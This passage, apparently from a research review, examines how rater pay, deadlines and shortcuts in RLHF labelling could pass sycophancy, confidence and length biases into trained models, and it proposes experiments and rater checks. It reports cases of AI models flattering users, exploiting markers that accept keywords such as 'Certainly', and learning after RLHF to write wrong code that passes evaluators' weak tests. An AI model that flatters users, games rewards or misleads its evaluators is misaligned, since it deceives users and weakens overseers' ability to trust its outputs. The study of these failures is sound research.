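Even when raters are careful, the policy amplifies the majority's preference, so an answer that 30% of them preferred almost disappears. This amplification also makes the policy sensitive to fairly small changes in the raters' behaviour. If 30% of labels follow the shortcut, the policy ends up giving the accurate answer 73% of the time. If 40% do, that share stays at its initial 50%, and if half do, it falls to 27%.

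Doubling the reward weight to 10 would raise the policy trained on coin flips to 98% but lower the policy trained on the shortcut to 12%. A developer who responded to weak-looking rewards by training harder would mostly fix the problem if the cause was noise, but make it worse if the cause was bias.

Real training only approximates this formula. The reward model has to score many kinds of answer at once, and its errors don't all affect the policy equally. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some errors are harmless to training or even help it, and a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers is often a poor predictor of the trained language model's performance. The formula is therefore better for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

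### When optimisation makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and sort possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their result is that training changes the share of agreeing answers by:

covariance of agreement and exp(reward/β) ÷ average of exp(reward/β)

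Both quantities describe the starting model's answers. Sycophancy rises when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to have a larger exp(reward/β) than corrections do.

In the shortcut example, if the accurate answer's reward is 0 and the agreeing answer's is 0.20, their exponentials are 1 and 2.73. Multiplying the two starting shares by the difference between the exponentials gives the covariance, ½ × ½ × 1.73, or 0.43. Dividing that by the average exponential, 1.86, gives 0.23, so agreement rises from 50% to 73%.

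The effect of the biased reward depends heavily on how often the model gave each answer at the start. If it had begun by giving the accurate answer 99% of the time, the same reward would have raised agreement only from 1% to 2.7%. A reward model that favours agreement does the most harm on questions where the starting model's answers are more evenly split between accuracy and agreement.

With light training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and falls if they score lower. Heavy training gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores, which can reverse the effect. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is unusually charming and scores 3. Agreeing answers score lower on average. If they start as 50% of the model's answers, their share falls to 45% with a reward weight of 0.5, but rises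 to 52% with a weight of 1 and 85% with a weight of 2. A developer who tested the model only after light training would be misled about the effect of heavier training.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the average gap back to the raters. For every mixed pair (one agreeing answer and one correction), they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into the reward gap it implies. The average of these gaps is their mixed-pair bias statistic. When a set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average if and only if this statistic is positive.

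Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative statistic. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of the time, while the other 10% contain such blatant errors that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs. But a 60% win rate implies a log-odds gap of only 0.41, while a 1% win rate implies −4.60, so the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences and the weighted average is −0.09. Raters who flip coins would weaken this protection against sycophancy, because their random choices limit how lopsided a rejection can be.

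The rule can also fail if no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is clearly positive but the fitted reward model slightly favours correction. They show that the rule still holds if the bias is large compared with the reward model's error in fitting the mixed pairs.

The bias they describe favours whatever the user believes, not one side of an argument. A developer can't remove it by balancing left-wing prompts with right-wing ones, because raters could favour responses that agree with the user in both cases.

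### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which they added a user's doubt or mistake. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human preferences.

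On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. That is a high share for questions with known answers, although the reward models still favoured correction on most prompts. The agreeing answers may have won partly on style, because the instruction to be supportive could have made them more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also small, at about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and laboratories often use much larger ones.

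The next test raised the optimisation pressure without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means more pressure. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

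This is good evidence that a reward model's bias predicts which way a policy will move. It isn't a completely independent check, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning answers, although the answers came from different language models. Nobody changed the raters or their incentives, so the results can't show how the reward models came to favour agreement.

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers feel supportive, even when the raters don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the effect of shared belief is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, since a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. A laboratory could test this by having both the prompt's writer and a stranger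 label the same pairs of answers. Having only strangers label the answers would probably reduce the bias rather than remove it, because a stranger might share a common misconception. Paying the prompt's writer more wouldn't correct the belief unless it also led the writer to look up the answer.

### Strain across a workforce

If many raters work under the same conditions, those conditions could themselves shift the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material changes what raters prefer. In their model, p₀ is the chance that an unaffected rater prefers a certain answer, f is the share of labels made under strain and δ is how far strain shifts that chance. The rate the reward model sees is:

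p₀ + fδ

If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts each by 15 percentage points, the overall rate moves by 3 points. When raters would otherwise split evenly between two responses, this creates a reward gap of 0.12. With the reward weight of 5 used earlier, that gap multiplies the odds by 1.8, moving a policy from 50% to 65%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate bias from correlation. Raters at the same vendor may make similar errors because they share schedules, instructions and material. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their labels then provide only as much statistical information as those of about 48 independent raters. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, fδ, but it makes the shift harder to measure and large accidental shifts more likely. On an evenly split question, the typical sampling error rises from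 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters to 7 with 48. A reward model trained on one such batch would learn an accidental shift as if it were a real preference.

These values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Nobody has measured them in RLHF work. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain affected the raters behind any particular model. They suggest that raters might carry strain over from moderation work, or might meet disturbing material while comparing answers about abuse or self-harm.

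The direction of the effect is the most speculative part of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's argument. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation and take longer to suggest help. That could happen, but raters worn down by emotional material might instead become impatient with gushing answers, or stop reading and choose at random. A vendor could test this by checking whether individual raters' preferences change as their exposure to such material builds up, but outsiders don't have the data. The proposed pilot study would measure the emotional style of three public versions of one model, which can validate the measures but can't show what caused any difference. An AI model also supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train those versions, so no human raters were involved in that part of the training.

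### Why pleasing a reviewer doesn't teach a model to please users

Raters who learn to please reviewers do not necessarily train models that please users, and the worked example shows what else is needed. In it, raters at two vendors conform to the same degree. Both groups judge half of the pairs carefully and choose what they expect the reviewer to choose on the other half.

The reviewers at one vendor like warm, confident answers and choose the accurate one only 20% of the time. The accurate answer wins 45% of comparisons overall, and the trained policy gives it 27% of the time. The reviewers at the other vendor are keen fact-checkers who choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. There, the accurate answer wins 80% of comparisons overall, and the policy gives it 99.9% of the time, more often than it would if every rater had followed their own careful judgment. The raters at both vendors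 are equally eager to please, but only the first group's labels produce a sycophantic model.

A training example contains only a user's message, two answers and a choice between them, so it doesn't show whether the rater was conforming to a reviewer. Raters who conform pass on the reviewer's taste, whatever it is. Raters with no reviewer to please would produce the same 27% if they sincerely chose the agreeable answer 55% of the time.

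The argument applies to other kinds of gaming. A rater who skims teaches the policy to write answers that appeal to someone who is skimming, rather than to skim. Those answers may be long and polished, and take the model more work to produce. A rater who saves all effort for recognisable golden questions leaves noise in the labels for harder questions. Those labels don't reward the policy for recognising tests, so it doesn't learn to do so from them.

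Evidence that raters feel pressure to conform to reviewers can't settle whether models inherit sycophancy from that conformity, because the answer depends on what the labels favour. It's reasonable to guess that reviewers' and users' tastes are probably similar, since both are people, often in a hurry, and an answer that charms one may well charm the other. In that case, conformity would tend to pass on sycophancy. The opposite guess is also reasonable, because a reviewer who has to justify each rejection may prefer to look for factual errors, which are easier to defend than a judgment about tone.

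### Demonstrations and rubrics

Demonstrations pass on raters' habits more directly, because the model imitates the text itself. Liu and colleagues model the quality of a written answer as a bell curve whose average rises with the rater's effort. Averaging over thousands of careless demonstrations therefore doesn't recover the quality of careful ones, although averaging over thousands of coin-flip labels at least recovers the right direction.

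Imitation also reproduces raters' errors at roughly the rate they make them, without the amplification that comes with reinforcement learning. If 30% of demonstrations repeat the parent's mistake about sound, a perfect imitator will repeat it 30% of the time. With preference labels, the same 70–30 split in favour of accuracy led to a policy that was accurate 99% of the time.

The two routes can combine, because RLHF usually starts from the model that has learned from demonstrations. If that model gives the accurate answer 70% of the time, training on the labels from the shared shortcut lowers the rate to 46%, compared with 27% if it starts at 50%. Good demonstrations therefore offer some protection against biased labels, but more optimisation pressure would gradually remove it.

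Some developers, including Meta for its Llama 3 models, have also let raters edit the answer they preferred. A hurried rater might add a friendly opening and leave a factual error alone. If the developer then labels the edited answer as better than the original, the two differ only in the opening. The pair would give the reward model an unusually clear signal to favour friendly openings but no signal about accuracy, because both answers contain the same error.

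The harm from a careless rubric depends on whether the marking errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, covers the case of random errors. If the marker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the useful training signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. A marker that flipped a coin on half of the answers would get a quarter of each kind wrong, so the factor would be ½, the same as θ for the coin-flipping rater. But when errors depend on something in the answer, such as its format or a keyword, a policy can learn to trigger them.

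In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted different kinds of errors in the software that marked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

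Wrongly accepting bad answers did lasting damage. When the marker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. They still mostly reasoned correctly, but they stopped improving because nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", using it led the models to write something like computer code, followed by an invented result. This style of answering was useless for the task, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

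A keyword that guarantees full marks is more extreme than most rubric criteria, which add a few points to a weighted total. In the homework rubric from earlier, an answer that earns its point for kindness still gains five more by being right. The danger grows if many rubric writers, short of time, use the same easy criterion, such as requiring every answer to acknowledge the user's view. A policy could then earn points across thousands of prompts with one habit, which it couldn't do if each writer made a different mistake.

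Unlike preference labels, rubrics have criteria that the developer can read, which makes it easier to catch one that openly rewards agreement. But this may not help with a criterion that looks as harmless as the word "python". Measuring the marker's error rate before training isn't enough either. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the marker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the models learned to produce more of those answers.

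## What trained models show about inheritance

The worked example shows how a rater's shortcut could reach a finished model, but not how often this happens. Most published studies cover one or two of the steps between a rater's working conditions and the finished model. Some analyse existing labels, some probe reward models, and others compare a language model before and after training. Hardly any vary how the raters worked, so much of the useful evidence comes from comparing paid raters with volunteers, experts and software.

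### Which answers win

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the raters' labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. The model correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

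No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. Training can amplify a six-point effect. A 56% win rate implies a reward gap of 0.24, and with the reward weight of 5 used earlier, training would raise the favoured answer's share from 50% to 77%. But we can't tell from this analysis why raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences.

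A chatbot can also flatter someone without endorsing any stated belief. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive protection of the user's self-image, which it calls social sycophancy. An answer might validate the user's feelings, avoid direct advice or accept a doubtful premise without comment. In 10,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset, 47% of preferred answers were indirect, against 41% of rejected ones, and 5% offered validation, against 4%. In both groups, 55% of answers accepted the user's premise. On 1,445 requests for advice from three other preference datasets, 38% of preferred answers offered validation, against 33% of rejected ones.

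Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 finished models on requests for advice. The models accepted the user's premise 88% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. Raters' preferences are unlikely to have caused this tendency if the answers they chose in the public datasets accept the premise no more often than the ones they rejected. However, those datasets may not be the ones used to train the 11 models.

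Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a test set, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF and to two datasets from very different kinds of rater. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values.

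| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Arena visitors earn nothing for voting, and no reviewer can reject their votes. Overall, they still favoured agreeable answers nearly as much as the crowdworkers did, and they favoured them far more than the crowdworkers when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. This shows that raters can prefer agreement without being paid.

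The comparison can't show that pay has no effect, because the datasets also differ in many other ways. Arena visitors judge answers to their own prompts, which makes agreement more tempting, and they may well vote in a hurry. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among crowdworkers but grew from 7.8 to 16.3 among Arena visitors. These opposite trends are hard to explain by a single shortcut that all raters apply in every case.

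### Confidence, length and favourite words

Working conditions could more plausibly cause a bias toward confident answers, because seeing through a confident mistake takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers missed errors that the authors caught when they carefully checked a sample of the answers, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the authors had found fewer.

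A vendor's usual quality checks would have missed this bias. All of the raters had a 100% approval rate on previous tasks. In a similar experiment in the same study, the raters marked down answers to the wrong question more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention.

It is less clear what advantage the authors had over the crowdworkers. The authors may have known more, spent longer or known what the experiment was about. Giving some crowdworkers twice as long would have helped to separate these explanations. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score, but good answers may sound assertive because their content is good. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is preliminary, because it rests largely on one model, Llama 2, sounding more assertive than others of similar quality.

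Reward models still penalise expressed uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

The same study tested agreement on questions that each reward model could get right unaided. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Three of the five shared a training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Differences between raters can't explain that spread, because the pipeline was the same. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on these reward models, so their results don't show how much of either bias would reach a chatbot.

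In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets with different kinds of label. Human annotators labelled one, the second used upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site, and software generated the third by prompting a model for better and worse answers. All three reward models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. People who upvote technical answers don't work under a vendor's time limits, and software isn't paid, so rushed raters can't be the general explanation for the preference for longer answers.

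With the human labels, training raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), and greater length accounted for about 98% of the gain in reward. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. The judges may also have favored longer answers.

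In the labels for all three datasets, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward models turned this slight imbalance into a strong bias toward longer answers. Part of the bias therefore arose during reward model training, after the raters had finished.

By 2026 several leading public reward models had the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues found that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the data to remove the old bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length can also push a policy towards exploiting other flaws in the reward, most likely a preference for sycophancy or expressed confidence. It cites work in which answers also grew longer when scored with rubrics. Criteria that reward including something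 carried 90.2% of the weight in those rubrics, so the easiest way to score well was to add more. A developer's choices can evidently create, reverse or redirect a length bias without any change in how raters work.

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", and some commentators have blamed the raters, many of whom live in Africa and Asia. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people like these raters prefer such words. They first compared text from versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after instruction tuning and preference training, to find words that the later version used more. They then built 30 pairs of scientific abstracts, matched for topic and length, with one abstract in each pair containing far more of those words.

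The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and paid them about $15 an hour on average. They excluded 187, including 158 for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

That result is weaker than it looks because the main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

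Even a real preference of 52.4% would be small. It implies a reward gap of about 0.10, which with a reward weight of 5 would raise the favoured abstract's share from 50% to 62%. By comparison, the adjective "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common in Llama. Participants chose the abstract containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, so labels like theirs would have discouraged the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does to readers who associate it with AI. Raters working a few years earlier might have reacted differently.

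They do not show whether any preference comes from age, region, dialect or skimming. Of these, only skimming has much to do with incentives. The study excluded the fastest readers, so any remaining preference came from people who read at least part of the text. Comparing their choices with those of the excluded readers would be an easy first check on whether haste matters.

### Mistakes that get past a careful reader

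More time helps raters only if they can use it to find the truth. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user's misconception, one that corrected the user and explained why and one that agreed persuasively. Five people other than the user judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had blocked access to the internet and other fact-checking tools, so more time would not have let workers look up answers they didn't know.

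The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. Anthropic had trained it on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two kinds of sycophancy fell. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. A reward model can thus score truth higher than flattery on average and still score flattery higher in particular cases, which fits the account of amplification in the previous section.

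Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to testing how a rater's shortcut affects the model being trained. They asked people to judge answers that small language models gave before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In another task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

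RLHF made the models more convincing without making them much more accurate. On the reading task, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was based on judgments from people who had worked without time limits, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was based on Chatbot Arena votes.

If deadlines on the original labels were the main cause, the model trained on untimed judgments should have been less misleading. It wasn't, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the untimed judgments came from the same kind of reading task and the policy may have learned more from them about how to argue persuasively on that task. The three-minute limit applied to the people evaluating the finished models, so it isn't direct evidence about deadlines during labelling.

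The programming result bears more directly on inheritance. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The researchers imitated this habit with an automated reward for any program that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for a problem, out of 34 on average. After training, wrong programs often passed the evaluators' own tests too, and they were harder to read. Evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training.

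Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward, which for programs meant passing every test. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. So a reward that copies a human shortcut can produce a model that exploits the shortcut, even when the people evaluating it played no part in its training.

It's less clear that the evaluators' incentives caused the shortcut. Evaluators in the main study earned $9 for a confident correct verdict on a program and $1 for a confident wrong one, so they had good reason to be accurate. They also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original model. Tests that expose a subtle bug are hard to write, and a bigger bonus might not have helped. A vendor that allowed two minutes per program could well get worse tests, but nobody in this study worked under that limit.

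### Sycophancy without paid raters

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot involved feedback from users, not paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after it began to flatter users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later post, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

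Nobody paid or timed those users, or checked their clicks against a reviewer's. But they were judging replies written to them, and flattery presumably works best on the person it is aimed at. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that signal drew on paid raters' labels, as RLHF rewards usually do, then those labels had been helping to limit the flattery.

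The episode wasn't a controlled test, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. Still, the episode shows that sycophancy can arise without rater incentives.

Sycophancy can also appear before preference training starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The researchers tested whether each version abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or showed social sycophancy. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points.

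Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. By the end of instruction tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. That percentage slightly overstates how much of the sycophancy was already there, because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would still score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so before that stage it had 92% of the later score but only 83% of the later excess over 50%.

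In OLMo 3, another of the models, the largest rise on the opinion test came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage. Those rewards don't involve raters' opinions, and it is unclear why they had this effect.

The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly different training data activated it. Instruction-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, and the models were trained on roughly 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples. But within the preference data, the winning answers activated it more than the losing ones in all three models. Preference training therefore still pushed the models towards sycophancy, even if other influences were larger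 or sometimes outweighed it.

This evidence counts against preference training as the main source in these models, but it doesn't rule out inheritance from raters. Developers used larger AI models to write much of the instruction-tuning data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. One company's chatbot could have picked up a preference from its raters, then passed it on through text used to train another developer's model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't trace it, because the larger models' training data is secret.

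AI judges can also reward sycophancy, even when their instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma chose between answers with guidance from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma may have learned that preference from human data earlier in its training, in which case AI feedback isn't always free of human influence.

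The wording of an AI judge's rubric also affects how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

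None of this makes rater incentives irrelevant. Paid raters might add to a bias that other people share, and the addition could be large.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned pay or time limits to raters and then trained models on the resulting labels. Such an experiment could use four groups from the same pool of raters.

| Group | Time per comparison | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
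| Unhurried | As long as needed | None |
| Deadline | Three minutes | None |
| Reviewer | As long as needed | Paid when a reviewer agrees |
| Deadline and reviewer | Three minutes | Paid when a reviewer agrees |

The researchers would assign raters at random after they had accepted the job, and set base pay so that all groups earned about the same per hour. Otherwise a difference between groups might reflect how much they earned. The raters should already do this kind of work. Telling them to favour flattery would build in the result the researchers wanted to test. The researchers would also need to record who quit, because a deadline could change the labels by driving careful raters away.

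Every group would judge the same pairs of answers to prompts that other people had written. In half the prompts, the user would hold a false belief that the researchers could check. The researchers would vary the answers' warmth, length and confidence separately from their accuracy, so that an accurate answer was sometimes the friendly one. Raters would need internet access, because extra time would help them little without it.

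The researchers would create another set of labels, without extra raters, by randomly flipping some of the unhurried group's labels until they were as inaccurate as the deadline group's. Training a model on these would show the effect of the same amount of label noise without any systematic bias.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in raters' accuracy from 70% to 65%, a study would need about 1,400 independent labels per group. But one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. If each person judged 50 pairs and their errors had a correlation of 0.05, the study would need about 4,700 labels per group, from 95 people. Training a useful reward model would probably take more. With 10,000 labels per group, an average of ten minutes per label and pay of $20 an hour, the raters would cost about $133,000 in total. The smaller vendor contracts that Lambert describes cost almost four times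 as much.

For each set of labels, the researchers would train several reward models from the same starting model, each on a different random half of the raters. That would show whether a difference between groups exceeded the difference between two batches of raters working under identical conditions. They would then train policies from a common starting point and compare them at equal distances from it, because noisy labels shrink reward gaps and a policy trained on them may look less sycophantic only because it has moved less.

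The main outcome would be how often each policy endorsed a false belief in new prompts, as judged by fact-checkers who had no time limit and didn't know which policy wrote each response. Accuracy, length and misplaced confidence would be useful secondary measures. The labels and reward gaps would also be useful, since they would show at which step from labels to rewards to policy an effect appeared or vanished.

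| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The deadline policy endorses more false beliefs than both the unhurried policy and the one trained on flipped labels | Time pressure creates a bias that the model inherits |
| The deadline policy behaves like the one trained on flipped labels | Time pressure adds noise but no particular taste |
| All policies become more sycophantic than the starting model, by the same amount | Raters share the taste whatever their conditions |
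| No policy becomes more sycophantic than the starting model | Any sycophancy came from earlier training |
| The groups' labels differ but their policies don't | The difference doesn't survive training |

A test using the reviewer groups would also need to compare their labels with what the reviewers preferred when judging the same pairs alone. If the labels moved towards those preferences, and the policies moved the same way, that would be good evidence that conformity passes from raters to models. It would count as inheritance even if strict reviewers had made the policies less sycophantic.

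A finding of no difference would count against inheritance only if it were precise. An estimate of zero that couldn't rule out a ten-point effect would be weak evidence. A few weeks of paid work by informed volunteers also couldn't reproduce months of fearing removal from a platform. Juzek and Ward say they couldn't fully simulate raters' working conditions either, for ethical and practical reasons.

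Laboratories could get a rougher answer from records they may already hold. When a vendor cuts its target time halfway through a project, the laboratory receives labels from before and after the cut. It could train a reward model on each batch and test both on the same false beliefs. It would have to account for changes in the tasks and in which raters stayed, but the labels would come from people who were doing their real jobs and could lose them.

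## Paying and checking raters differently

Vendors and laboratories can change how they pay and check raters without waiting for that experiment. Most proposals come from economic theory, and researchers have tested few of them on working raters. A scheme can make raters more careful without removing bias in which answers they choose.

### Letting a reward model pick the golden questions

A golden question must have a clear answer and look like ordinary work. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to meet both requirements. The company takes pairs of answers from the ordinary workload, has the reward model estimate how likely one answer is to be preferred over the other, and keeps the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any bad pairs. The company needs a few dozen to a hundred questions, because a smaller set is easier for raters to game.

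In most of six public datasets, the reward model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on the research platform Prolific. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Each earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the other pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, as surveys often do to check attention.

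| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: got both right | Missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better raters from worse ones by 11 points, and the instructed questions by 7. That four-point difference could easily be chance, because sampling error with so few people and only seven pairs each would typically be about five points. Since everyone was eligible for the bonus, the experiment tests only how well golden questions identify people who are already accurate, not whether the questions make people more careful.

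Golden questions with very certain answers also let through raters who skim. The reward model was more than 99.99% certain of the better answer to each of the two golden questions, which implies a gap of at least 9.2 between the answers' rewards. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater who looks at every pair half as attentively sees a gap of 4.6 and still gets 99% of such questions right. That rater has an 82% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right, while a rater who flips a coin on half of the pairs has almost no chance.

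Choosing questions this way probably favours raters who share the reward model's views. Suppose a rater reads everything closely but disagrees with the reward model on one in ten of its confident pairs. She has a 68% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 golden questions right and a 12% chance of getting all 20.

The Prolific experiment can't show how much this matters, because the researchers also used a reward model to choose the other seven pairs. They kept only pairs where the model gave the recorded winner more than a 90% chance of being better, so someone who disagreed with reward models could look careless throughout. In one pair, about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material, a careful person could defend either answer as safer. One answer said that no legal workaround exists, while the other mentioned public-domain works and fair dealing, which are legal.

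If a reward model has learned to favour agreement, some of the pairs it scores confidently may reward agreement too, and the vendor will then pay new raters to repeat the old raters' bias. A likelier problem is that the method leaves out many of the pairs that would expose a rater who judges by charm. When a charming answer is wrong and a blunt one is right, the reward model will often be unsure, so the pair never becomes a golden question. A vendor would have to write such pairs by hand and check the facts.

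### Asking the same question twice

Self-consistency monitoring needs no answer key. The company slips some comparisons into a rater's work twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. Liu and colleagues use their coin-flipping model, where θ is the share of pairs that get her full attention. Careful raters waver too, so they add δ, the share of carefully read pairs on which she ends up guessing. The chance that her two choices match is:

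½ + θ(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater agrees with her own earlier answers 95% of the time, compared with 86% for one who attends to 80% of pairs and 50% for one who answers at random. A company that sees 86% agreement can calculate that the rater attends to 80% of pairs (θ = 0.8) without knowing which answers were right.

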